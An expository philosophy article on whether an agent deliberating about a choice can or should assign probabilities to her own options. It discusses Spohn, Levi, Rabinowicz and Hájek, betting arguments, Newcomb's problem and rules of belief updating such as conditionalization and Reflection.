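# Self-prediction and the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction

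## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

"Deliberation crowds out prediction" is a thesis in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. It holds that a person who is still deciding what to do does not, or should not, assign probabilities to the actions she is choosing between. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued for it in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), while comparing mathematical models of choice. Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan, defended it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007).

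Alan Hájek, a critic of the thesis, gives a small example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. A diner will have either red or white wine tonight. Suppose that her companion, who has often watched her order, is 70% confident that she will have red. Can the diner also be 70% confident of red while she is still choosing? Hájek sees nothing wrong with this. Spohn thought that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one can do or not do as one pleases. To judge between them, it helps to know what 70% confidence is and what decision theorists want to use it for.

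### Credences, bets and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, measured by a probability between 0 and 1. One way to measure it is by the price a person considers fair for a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow would consider 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines betting rates using a bet's price, which the buyer pays, and its stake, which she collects if she wins. An agent's betting rate is the price divided by the stake for a bet that she would as readily buy as sell. If she regards 90 as the fair price for a bet that pays 200, her rate is 90/200 = 0.45. If her credence in winning is also 0.45, she expects to break even, because she would gain 110 or lose 90, and 0.45 × 110 − 0.55 × 90 = 0.

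Measuring credence with bets requires some idealising. A real bookmaker who offers a bet on rain may know something about the weather, so the offer itself can change the customer's credence. Theorists avoid this problem by imagining a bookmaker with no private information. A bet that the diner will order red raises a worse problem, because she can win it by ordering red.

Conditional probability is the credence in one thing given another, usually defined as a ratio: P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If someone has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow, and 0.4 that it will rain and the match will be cancelled, then their credence that the match will be cancelled given rain is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

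Expected utility combines belief and desire. It is the average of how good an act's possible outcomes are (their utilities), weighted by each outcome's probability. The standard advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

### Savage, Jeffrey and the probability of an act

Decision theorists disagree about which things get probabilities in such a calculation. Leonard Savage, whose theory of 1954 is the one economists know best, separated acts, states of the world and consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the scheme with a walk in doubtful weather. Here it is with invented utilities and a credence of 0.3 in rain:

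| | No rain (0.7) | Rain (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | very comfortable: 10 | miserable and wet: 0 |
| Stroll with umbrella | comfortable: 6 | comfortable: 6 |

Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for taking it. At a credence of 0.5 in rain, the figures are 5 and 6, so taking it is better. The walker never needs a probability that she will take the umbrella. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and only states and sets of states have probabilities. For Levi, this restriction applies within a single decision problem and doesn't make acts and states different kinds of thing. "She takes the umbrella" is an act in her own problem, but it could be a state in the problem of a friend who is deciding whether to bring a spare.

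Savage's model is neat, but it requires states to be independent of the acts. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a state independent of what she does, when studying makes it more likely. Peter Fishburn's later model avoids this problem by giving each act its own set of probabilities for the consequences. It still assigns no probabilities to the acts themselves, and Spohn thought it the most natural of the models he compared.

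Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, went further and dropped Savage's divisions altogether. In his theory acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and an agent has both a probability and a desirability for each. The desirability of a proposition *p* is an average over the different ways *p*₁, *p*₂, ... in which it could be true:

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*p*ᵢ) × P(*p*ᵢ|*p*)

When *p* is an act, this is its expected utility, with the outcomes weighted by their probability given the act. The proposition that the diner orders red has a probability, like any other proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is as if the agent assessed her own options from a third-person perspective. Levi objected to agents assigning probabilities to their own options. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Rabinowicz hold that such probabilities make sense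 and that deliberation often needs them.

Jeffrey's formula doesn't settle the matter, even though the ratio definition of P(*p*ᵢ|*p*) has P(*p*) in the denominator. Rabinowicz rejects the strong form of the thesis, but he points out that an agent could have credences in consequences given her acts without having credences in the acts, provided that someone could in principle fill the gaps consistently. Jeffrey later accepted gaps of this kind. Levi also accepts a theory that uses only the probabilities of consequences given each option, but he rejects Jeffrey's original requirement that every proposition have a probability.

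### Newcomb's problem

The best-known dispute in decision theory, over Newcomb's problem, is relevant here. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both.

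| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news, weighing outcomes by their probability given the act. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theorists then take one box, because taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

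Causal decision theorists choose the act that they expect to bring about the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The money is already in the box or it isn't. If *q* is the agent's credence that it is there, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so they take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as between auspicious acts and efficacious ones. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus, then argues for taking two boxes in every version of the problem that is possible with present-day technology.

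### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz separates two claims that the slogan runs together.

- **Weak thesis:** in a situation of choice, an agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among.
- **Strong thesis:** in a situation of choice, an agent does not assign any probability at all to any of those options.

The diner's probability of 0.7 for red is compatible with the weak thesis but not with the strong one. The strong thesis implies the weak one, but many philosophers have accepted only the weak one. Jeffrey, for example, thought an agent could have probabilities for her options so long as none was extreme. Most of the debate is about the strong thesis, whose chief defenders are Spohn and Levi.

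Levi was not happy with the wording and preferred to speak of serious possibilities, meaning whatever is compatible with everything the agent is certain of. Something can have probability 0 and still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability is 1 that the share of heads settles at one half, yet a sequence that never settles remains possible. Similarly, an agent with infinitely many equally likely options might give each of them probability 0 and still regard each as a serious possibility. Levi's weak thesis therefore requires only that the agent judge every option to be a serious possibility.

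His strong thesis also covers combinations of options. If the restaurant offers red, white and beer, the diner has no credence in "red or white" either. Her only credences about her choice are 1 that she will take one of the three and 0 that she will take none. These refinements make no difference when the choice is between two wines.

"Prediction" is a slightly misleading word in the slogan, because the strong thesis excludes noncommittal credences as well as forecasts. Hájek, for example, gives a credence of one in a million to each ticket in a million-ticket lottery without predicting which will win. If a diner is torn and gives a credence of exactly one half to choosing red, that conflicts with the thesis as much as feeling nearly sure would.

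### What the thesis leaves alone

Defenders of the strong thesis deny less than the slogan suggests, because they object to unconditional credences about one's own choice. The diner may still think it 80% likely that she will order white given that the kitchen has fresh fish. This exemption for conditional credences has a limit, discussed below.

They also mean only the options of the person deliberating, at the time she deliberates. This allows the companion's 70%, as well as credences about past acts and other people's acts. Marion Ledwig notes in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory* that Spohn's principle does not apply to these. The defenders have disagreed about one's own future acts. Levi lets an agent regard her later choices just as she regards a stranger's. Spohn was more reluctant in 1977. He said that if he remarks that he is very unlikely to wear shorts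 outdoors next winter, he is really expressing a credence about the circumstances, namely that it is unlikely to be warm enough or that anyone will pay him to do it. Ledwig responds with the example "I am unlikely to run 100 metres in 9 seconds next year". On Spohn's reading, this means that the occasion for such a run is unlikely to arise. But the occasion might well arise, at the Olympics for example, and the speaker would still be too slow. By 1999 Spohn had accepted probabilities for future acts.

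The sprinter's case also shows why control matters. These authors define an option as something the agent is sure she will do if she chooses it. Whether she will manage to run that fast, or whether the waiter will bring the right bottle, concerns how a choice is carried out, and she may have any credence about that. Spohn admits that such control is relative to a model. Going from here to there counts as an act only if the modeller agrees to ignore what might get in the way.

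### "Cannot", "should not" and "has no use for"

Much of the dispute depends on how strongly the claim is interpreted. On the strong version, nobody can deliberate and have a credence about the outcome at the same time. A single diner who has a credence of 0.7 that she will choose red wine, and who goes on weighing it against white, is a counterexample. Rabinowicz sets out a weaker version without endorsing it, in which the diner has the credence all along and can consult it if someone asks, but it is unavailable to whatever part of her mind does the choosing.

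Hájek attacks the claim that you cannot *rationally* have credences about what you will do while you are deliberating about it. The torn diner is not a counterexample, because she may be irrational, but defenders of the claim have to show what is irrational about her.

Spohn's 1977 principle was that an adequate model of decision must not contain probabilities for acts. He argued that they play no role in the choice and that nobody could infer them from what the agent chooses or prefers. Thirty years later, Levi insisted that neither he nor Spohn had ever called such credences incoherent in themselves. An agent could have them, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" that accompanies deliberation without affecting it, and she should not let them fix her betting rates and expected utilities. This position is more modest than the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, and a critic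 can answer it just by finding something useful that the credences do.

### How a gap spreads

An agent who gives up a credence in one of her options has to give up others too. Let A be the diner's ordering red, and let E be her waking tomorrow with a headache. Her credence in the headache must be the average of its probability with red and its probability without, weighted by how likely red is:

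P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + [1 − P(A)] × P(E|not-A)

Solving for P(A) gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not-A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)]

Suppose she thinks a headache is 80% likely if she has red and 20% likely if she doesn't, and her overall credence in a headache is 0.38. Then her credence that she will have red must be P(A) = (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3. Her other credences fix this value even if she has never asked herself how likely she is to order red. With those conditional credences, she can lack a credence in having red only if she also lacks one in getting a headache.

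The same holds for any event whose probability she thinks depends on her choice. The formula breaks down only when P(E|A) and P(E|not-A) are equal, because the denominator is then zero, and in that case her credence in E does not constrain her credence in A. Spohn drew this consequence himself and accepted it, while Hájek considers it a drawback. Giving a range instead of an exact probability does not always avoid the problem. If she says only that the chance of a headache is between 0.2 and 0.8, nothing follows about which wine she expects to choose. If she narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.5, her credence that she will choose red has to be between one sixth and one half.

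Conditional credences can have the same effect, so their exemption is limited. Suppose that, besides the 0.8 and the 0.2, the diner has a credence of about 0.63 that she had red given a headache tomorrow, and about 0.10 that she had red given no headache. Rabinowicz shows that four such numbers give two equations in two unknowns, which here lead back to credences of 0.3 in red and 0.38 in the headache. So the diner may keep her credences about consequences given acts, but she cannot in general add credences about acts given consequences.

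In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is the event that depends on the act in this evidential sense. Levi takes the predictor's reliability to be the probability of a choice given the prediction of it. The evidential theorist needs the reverse, the probability of the prediction given the choice. To get it, she must assign an unconditional probability to the prediction, which yields a probability for her own act. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. But his conclusion depends on how reliability is defined. Neal defines it as the probability of a correct prediction given the choice, which lets the evidential theorist do her calculation without assigning a probability to her own act.

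The causal theorist does use an unconditional credence, the *q* above. If the predictor is 90% reliable, a *q* of 0.5 implies that her credence in taking one box is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. But taking two boxes yields $1,000 more at every value of *q*, so she can choose without assigning *q* a value. The strong thesis would cause her more difficulty in a problem where the better act depends on *q*.

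## The case against probabilities for one's own options

Spohn's first argument for keeping an agent's credences about which option she will choose out of decision theory is that they aren't needed to explain her choice. Suppose the diner has worked out that white wine has a utility of 14 for her tonight and red has a utility of 10. She orders white, and would do so whether her credence in ordering it was 0.3 or 0.9. An agent's choice depends on how much she likes each option, which depends on what she expects to follow from it and how much she would like those results.

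Spohn adds that no observer could discover the diner's credence in ordering white. An observer can infer a person's credence in rain from the bets she accepts and from when she carries an umbrella. But none of the diner's choices would change with her credence in ordering white, so a modeller who included one would be making up a number. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn thinks this argument makes the strong thesis so intuitively plausible.

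As it stands, though, the argument is about models, and the diner might have a credence that a good model leaves out. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with the utilities of states, which Savage's theory also leaves out because the agent's acts cannot affect them. The walker can't change the weather, so how much she would like a dry evening for its own sake is irrelevant to whether she takes an umbrella, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't care about the weather.

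Spohn's other argument is about credence itself, and it uses bets.

### Betting on one's own order

If people's bets reflect their credences, an agent's credence that she will order red should make her willing to bet on it at good enough odds. Spohn argues that she instead considers only what she stands to gain, and accepts the bet if the gain is big enough to make ordering red her favourite option.

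Rabinowicz gives a numerical example that fits the diner. Suppose white is worth 14 to her and red is worth 10. If she takes a bet on red that costs 10 and pays 15, she can order red and get 10 plus a net gain of 5. That total of 15 is more than white is worth, so the bet is worth taking. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, red with the bet is worth only 10 + 2 = 12, so she would rather refuse it and have white. She takes one bet and refuses the other, even though the price is two thirds of the stake in both cases.

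This couldn't happen with rain. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects to gain 0.7 × 15 − 10 = 0.5 from the larger bet and 0.7 × 6 − 4 = 0.2 from the smaller one, so she buys both. At a credence of 0.6 she expects to lose on both and buys neither. But the diner finds a bet on red that costs 95 and pays 100 as attractive as the one that costs 10, because both have a net gain of 5. She turns down a bet that costs 1 and pays 4, because its net gain is only 3. She therefore accepts a rate of 0.95 and refuses a rate of 0.25, the reverse of how people bet on things they have opinions about. This means she has no betting rate for red and, if credences are betting rates, no credence either.

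Rabinowicz objects that the price of the bet matters unless she is certain that she will order red once she has bet on it, because she loses what she paid if she orders white. Suppose she is 95% sure that she would order red. Then the bet that costs 95 is worth 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × (14 − 95) = 10.2, which is less than the 14 she would get by simply having white. The bet that costs 10 is worth 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × (14 − 10) = 14.45, so she should still take it.

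It is hard to see how she could be certain that she will decide on red after betting on it. Being in control only lets her be sure that she will have red if she decides on red. Being certain of her own rationality would be enough. But if she is certain that she will choose rationally, and can work out which choice is rational, then she is certain that she won't take the other options, which the weak thesis rules out. Spohn would then be arguing for the strong thesis by denying the weak one, and Rabinowicz doubts that he meant to.

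Rabinowicz repairs the argument so that it no longer assumes the diner is certain of anything. Suppose she has a low credence in ordering red, say 0.1, because she prefers white. Someone offers her the bet that costs 10 and pays 15. She now thinks that she will probably take it and then probably order red, so her credence jumps to, say, 0.8. But her betting rate is supposed to be a standing disposition to accept certain bets if anyone offers them, so it can't depend on whether someone has just made an offer. Since offering the bet to measure her credence changes it, she has no credence in ordering red if credences have to be betting rates.

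But the repaired argument works just as well for next Friday's dinner. If she were offered a bet today that she will order red on Friday, she would have a reason to take it and then order red, so the offer would raise her credence that she will order red on Friday too. Then she couldn't have credences about any of her future choices. Some philosophers might accept this, but Levi doesn't. In *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, Ledwig (2005) also argues that Spohn's principle is better understood as covering acts that the agent can perform now.

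Rabinowicz considers a way to limit the argument to present options, so that it doesn't rule out probabilities for future ones. Suppose the diner will forget the bet as soon as she has made it, and won't hear of it again until after Friday's dinner. The bet then gives her no motive to order red, so the price she accepts reveals her credence. This assumption is unrealistic, but so is the assumption that the bookmaker has no private information. The method doesn't work for tonight's wine if she has to decide about the bet and the wine at the same moment, because she has no time to forget the bet.

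But if she decides about the bet and the wine at the same moment, she seems to be choosing one combination of wine and bet rather than making two decisions. Levi sets up his own argument this way.

### Levi's four combined options

Someone offers the diner a bet on white that pays 100, at a price of P. Levi treats accepting or refusing the bet as doubling the number of options. She now has four:

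| | Accept the bet on white | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Order white | 14 + 100 − P | 14 |
| Order red | 10 − P | 10 |

At a price of 99, these are worth 15, 14, −89 and 10, so she should order white and take the bet. The same is true at any price below 100. At 100, white is worth 14 with or without the bet, and above 100 she loses money by betting. The highest price she would pay is therefore the whole stake, which makes her betting rate for white 1.

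If credences are betting rates, her credence in ordering white is 1 and her credence in ordering red is 0. Levi points out that the price exactly equals the stake, and he takes this to show that she is absolutely certain. The figures of 14 and 10 don't matter as long as she prefers white. If beer were also worth 14, the same reasoning would make her certain of "white or beer". In general, an agent who uses her credences in her options as betting rates has to be certain that she will choose an admissible option.

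Levi then uses the weak thesis that every option must be a serious possibility for the agent. The diner is certain that she won't order red, so red isn't one of her options and only white is left. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the available options are always just the admissible ones, and a principle such as "maximise expected utility" never rules anything out.

This isn't a contradiction, and Levi doesn't claim it is. He thinks principles of choice are meant for an agent to police herself, so they must sometimes rule out something she could otherwise do. If they never did, that would be "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", so he gives up the agent's credences about her own options.

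He could have given up the weak thesis. In ordinary speech, an option is available if the agent is able to take it, and Hájek observes that someone who is certain that she will order red is still able to order white. If "available" means this, the diner can be certain that she won't order red, and red is still an option that the principle of maximising expected utility can rule out. Rabinowicz also finds Levi's restriction controversial, though he grants it for the sake of argument. A milder condition would exclude an act only if the agent believes that she wouldn't do it even if she gave it some thought. Beer could then still be an option for a diner who is sure that she won't order it only because she doesn't expect to consider it.

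Hájek also objects that a rational agent needn't be certain of her own rationality, since her evidence for it is rarely that good. This is true, but Levi derives the certainty from the bets rather than assuming it. The objection therefore works only against someone who no longer treats credences as betting rates.

Hájek also has a stronger objection. Even if the diner is certain that she will choose rationally, she may deliberate because she doesn't yet know which choice is rational. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees this at once. Hájek replies that such an agent doesn't deliberate at all, so the thesis ought to be that rationality crowds out deliberation. Levi's table supports this, because it already contains the 14 and the 10. While the diner is still working out which wine she prefers, nothing sets the rate for a bet on white at 1. Levi's argument applies only after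 she has settled on a preference and before she acts on it, and people do most of their deliberating earlier than that.

Ties cause a different problem. Suppose red and white are both worth 14, and the diner may buy a bet on red or a bet on white, but not both. She would pay up to 100 for the bet on red, because she can then order red at no loss. She would also pay up to 100 for the bet on white, for the same reason. As Rabinowicz points out, Levi's method then gives her a credence of 1 in each, which is incoherent. Levi replies that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets. That is right, since she would spend 200 to win 100, but Rabinowicz's diner can buy only one. Levi also says that a tie leaves the highest price for either bet undetermined, but it is hard to see why, since the arithmetic is the same as before. Rabinowicz notes that a defender of the strong thesis might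 welcome the incoherence. If credences in the options lead straight to it, the weak thesis isn't needed. But a procedure that yields certainty of two incompatible things may be measuring something other than belief.

### Swerving and accelerating

Rabinowicz's main objection to Levi is that the table doesn't show that the diner is willing to take the bet considered by itself. At a price of 100, she is willing to order white, and she is willing to order white and take the bet. But if she has any doubt about whether she will order white after taking the bet, she is risking 100 to gain nothing.

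Rabinowicz compares the diner to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to change lanes and accelerate together, and prefers this to only changing lanes. But accelerating is a good idea only if he also changes lanes, so he shouldn't accelerate unless he is sure he will. Similarly, Rabinowicz thinks the bets on white that the diner would take "period" should fix her betting rate for white, not the bets she would take along with choosing white.

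Levi replied in 2007 that the table rules out such doubts. Ordering white and taking the bet is by hypothesis a single option, and an agent must be sure that she will carry out any option she chooses. He thinks a bet "on its own" is most naturally one where the diner doesn't control the wine, perhaps because her host is choosing. Then she can only take the bet or refuse it, her preference for white is irrelevant unless she engages in wishful thinking, and she may have whatever credence the evidence supports. Levi concludes that the objection supports him, because in that case she isn't deliberating about the wine and so no deliberation crowds out her prediction.

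Levi is right that someone who chooses a package has no reason to worry about whether the other half of it will arrive. But if the diner chooses the wine and the bet together, the price she will pay reflects which wine she likes. We can't use it to measure the credence in question, which was what she expected to order before she chose. Levi comes close to agreeing when he writes that a betting rate in this setting would not reveal how probable the agent thinks it is that she will do the act.

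It isn't clear that 1 is her betting rate. Rabinowicz defines the rate by a bet that the agent would as readily buy as sell. At a price of 100, the diner would much rather sell, because she could collect the 100, order red, pay out nothing and end up with 110. She would gladly take either side at any price between 4 and 100, because she can always order the wine that makes her win. Levi allows that a betting rate may not exist here. The lack of a rate would fit Spohn's view that she has no betting rate for her options better than it would fit Levi's argument, which assumes that her rate is 1.

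### Whether a credence has to be a betting rate

Rabinowicz agrees that if every credence has to be a betting rate, a deliberating agent has no credences for her options. But he would rather give up the connection between credences and betting rates. Betting is one way to act on a belief, and it is a bad way to measure the belief when the offer of a bet changes that belief.

Hájek gives an example that has nothing to do with choosing. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, and he imagines himself pounding his pillow at 5 a.m. He clearly had a credence about falling asleep before the bet came along, so the bet is just a poor way to measure it.

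Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, makes the same complaint against Levi. He thinks Levi's argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. In his view, if wagers can't elicit a credence about one's own act, this shows only that the credence is hard to measure, not that it is incoherent.

Hájek points out that Levi doesn't always treat credences as betting rates either. According to a well-known argument for the standard rule for updating credences, someone who breaks the rule will accept a series of bets that she considers fair at the time but that together are certain to lose her money. Levi replied in 1988 that she would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets. But then she is refusing bets that she considers fair, so the bets she is willing to accept no longer match her credences.

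If belief isn't tied to choice, it is less clear what a credence of 0.7 is. Frank Ramsey, who founded the betting approach in 1926, took it to be the extent to which we are prepared to act on the belief, and rejected the idea that it is the intensity of a feeling. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why his model has no room for credences in present options. They compare the model to a bank of switches, one for each gamble, which the agent can turn on or off. The pattern of settings reveals her credences and utilities. Suppose she can turn on gamble A, and someone adds gamble B, which pays her if she turns on A. This just attaches a prize to A's switch. The value of taking both gambles is the value of A plus the prize, and her credence that she will take A doesn't appear in the calculation.

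So the strong thesis is true within Ramsey's model, but Liu and Price think it is trivial to build another model in which it is false. Their example is an agent with a digital assistant that estimates the probability of each of her possible acts from records of what she has liked and bought. The model uses her own credences where she has them and the assistant's where she doesn't, so every option has a probability. Even if, as one might feel, the assistant's 70% is no more the diner's own credence than her companion's is, the example shows that an argument from Ramsey's switches is about agents as Ramsey models them. A further argument is needed to show that people are like that.

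Rabinowicz also tries to save some connection with betting. Suppose the diner makes a commitment about a bet on red, with a stake of 100 and a fixed price, under which the other party decides whether she has to buy the bet or sell it. She has no idea which it will be, and doesn't even have a probability for it. The commitment therefore gives her no reason to favour either wine. If her credence in ordering red is 0.3, she can expect the following:

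| Price | If she has to buy | If she has to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | −10 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −10 | +10 |

Rabinowicz borrows Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown, by which one picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Refusing is worth 0, so the diner should accept the commitment only at a price of 30, and her credence is 30/100.

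This is ingenious, but it works only if she doesn't find out which side of the bet she has until she has ordered. Otherwise she will order whichever wine wins, and even a slight suspicion about her side gives her a motive to do so. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare and that nobody could use the method in practice. The result also depends on the decision rule. Levi's own rule for these cases breaks ties by looking at the worst outcome, and under it she would refuse, since at a price of 30 she could lose 30 as a buyer or 70 as a seller. At most, the commitment shows that a credence in one's own option could be related to some disposition to bet. It doesn't show that people have such credences while deliberating.

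### What is left of the arguments

Without the assumption that credences are betting rates, the betting arguments show only that bets are a poor way to find out what someone expects to choose. Levi accepted this about his own argument. In 2007 he wrote that he had always meant its conclusion to depend on that assumption, and that he couldn't blame Rabinowicz for missing this because he hadn't said so.

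Levi's argument about vacuous principles then lacks its starting premise, because the problem arises only with a betting rate of 1. Suppose the diner's credence is 0.9 that she will order white and 0.1 that she will order red. Both are serious possibilities, as the weak thesis requires, and the principle of maximising expected utility excludes red. The principle is therefore not vacuous, and she keeps her credences.

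The argument that doesn't rely on bets is the one Spohn put first, that credences in one's own options serve no purpose. Levi also falls back on it when he calls them useless to a deliberator.

Rabinowicz replies that a credence need not disappear just because it is useless. If the diner had a credence of 0.3 this morning that she would order red, based on what she usually orders, it isn't clear why she should have to drop it when the menu arrives. He also thinks such credences can be useful. If an option looks unattractive at first and an agent considers herself unlikely to take it anyway, she can sensibly spend less time thinking about it. He adds that an agent's credences in her options may shift as she deliberates and affect what she chooses.

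Spohn told Rabinowicz that these replies treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, and that he thought it entirely inadequate for that purpose. This protects his principle about models, but the slogan is about deliberation. If decision theory doesn't describe deliberation, the fact that it doesn't need these credences is weak evidence that people who are deliberating don't have them, or shouldn't. Hájek adds that credences mainly serve to register uncertainty, and the diner is uncertain about what she will order whether or not this helps her choose.

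### The consequences for decision theory

Levi believed the thesis had broad consequences, including for standard assumptions about games and sequences of choices. He also thought it ruled out some of the main theories of choice.

Jeffrey's original theory assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts. Spohn considered repairing it by removing these probabilities, along with those of any events that depend on the acts, and found that the result would differ from Fishburn's model only in minor ways. The repaired theory would have no expected utility for "red or white", for instance, because Jeffrey's theory calculates this by averaging the values of red and white, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each. This is a small loss, since nobody can order "red or white". But if the only objection to these probabilities is that they are unnecessary, including them is a mild fault in Jeffrey's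 theory.

Levi's case against causal decision theory is more ambitious. When states are probabilistically independent of acts, Savage's theory already applies, and causal decision theory agrees with it. The two are supposed to disagree in cases such as Newcomb's problem, but Levi doesn't count these as proper decision problems. Some causal decision theorists accept the strong thesis, and Levi challenges them to explain how their advice ever differs from Savage's. He asks "why all the fuss?" if it never does.

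Neal reports another complaint that Levi made about Newcomb's problem in 1975. Levi took the predictor's accuracy to be the share of all his predictions that are correct. On this reading, the problem doesn't have a definite answer. Suppose that 95 people in 100 take both boxes, and that the predictor expects everyone to do so. He is right 95% of the time but wrong about everyone who takes one box, so an evidential decision theorist has no reason to take one box. Neal's definition of reliability avoids this, because it requires the predictor to be equally accurate about both groups. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) also defends Newcomb problems as real counterexamples to evidential decision theory, arguing that agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts.

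Does causal decision theory need credences in one's options? Joyce said in 2002 that nothing in it forces agents to predict their own acts. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula for an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses are that the money is in the box and that it isn't. The formula doesn't mention the probability of A. But it does use the unconditional probability of each K, and Hájek points out that a gap in the agent's credences about her acts spreads to any K that she thinks is correlated with them.

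This doesn't affect the choice in the standard Newcomb problem, but it does in others. Suppose the agent may take one of two closed boxes, left or right. If the predictor expected her to take the right box, he put $100 in the left one. If he expected her to take the left box, he put $150 in the right one. Let *q* be her credence that he expected left. Then the left box is worth (1 − *q*) × $100 and the right box is worth *q* × $150, so a causal decision theorist should take the right box if *q* is above 0.4 and the left box if it is below. If the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever box people take, and *p* is her credence that she will take the left box, then *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, and the right box is better if *p* is above 0.375. Without a value for *p*, or at least some limits on it, she can't tell which box to take.

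A theory that uses only the probabilities of consequences given each option, the kind Levi accepts, doesn't have this difficulty. The left box is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10 and the right box is worth 0.1 × $150 = $15, so she should take the right one. Levi would count this against causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist would say that the $10 and the $15 measure how good the news of each act would be, not what the act would bring about, and that her credence in her own act matters to her choice. Spohn's premise that such credences play no role in choosing is therefore true on some theories of choice and false on others, and anyone who uses it against causal decision theory is assuming what they need to prove.

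## The case that ordinary rules of belief still apply

Even if the diner had no use for a credence about which wine she will order, she might still have to have one, because the usual rules of rational belief also apply to beliefs about one's own choices. This is Hájek's positive case against the strong thesis. Since probability is our best theory of uncertainty, he thinks the natural starting point is that someone deliberating may have credences about her options, which he calls "option-credences". He then argues that the strong thesis conflicts with several rules that many philosophers already accept.

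### A credence that comes and goes

Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences. When someone learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any X should equal her old credence in X given E:

P_new(X) = P(X|E)

Someone who thinks a match is 80% likely to be cancelled if it rains should become 80% confident of the cancellation when she learns that it is raining.

At noon the diner isn't thinking about dinner, and her credence that she will order red tonight is 0.5, which Levi allows. At seven she starts to deliberate and, according to the strong thesis, loses that credence. At ten past seven she settles on red and gains a credence close to 1. Conditionalization can't produce either change, because it only replaces one credence with another. Hájek adds that the loss at seven violates even the weaker rule that credences should change only in response to evidence. If that rule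 is right, the diner has to keep her credence when she starts to deliberate.

This strengthens Rabinowicz's question about why she should drop a harmless credence. At seven she still has the evidence for her noon estimate of 0.5 and remembers how she reached it. Levi answers that she has to give up the estimate in order to choose. Hájek thinks Levi in particular needs to justify this, since Levi holds that a person should change her view only if the change serves the goals of her inquiry. Levi could say that giving up the estimate keeps the principles of choice from becoming vacuous, but his argument for that assumes that credences are betting rates.

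Hájek's other complaint about conditionalization is weaker. When the diner decides on red, she should update her credence in a headache to P(headache|red), which the ratio definition leaves undefined if she had no credence in red. But Hájek has long argued against the ratio definition. If he is right that she can have a conditional credence of 0.8 without a credence in red, she can use it as soon as she has decided.

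### Expecting to have no opinion

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle (1984) requires a person's current credence in something to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks that tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% confident of rain on Saturday. Her credence in rain that day should now be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

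If the diner knows at noon that she will be deliberating at seven, and she accepts the strong thesis, she expects to have no credence in red at seven. She then has no expected later credences to average, yet her credence at noon is 0.5. Hájek concludes that she violates Reflection.

This objection depends on Reflection, a principle with well-known exceptions. Briggs collects several in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). In David Christensen's example, you are certain that you will take a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. You shouldn't be 99% confident of it now. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you ate. You will then be only 10% confident that you had spaghetti, because you have it for one dinner in ten, but that is no reason to doubt what is on your plate now. *Superconditioning* (2024) reports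 wide agreement that Reflection doesn't hold in general, and notes that philosophers often restrict it to cases where someone gains information. Spohn (2023) supplements it with a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

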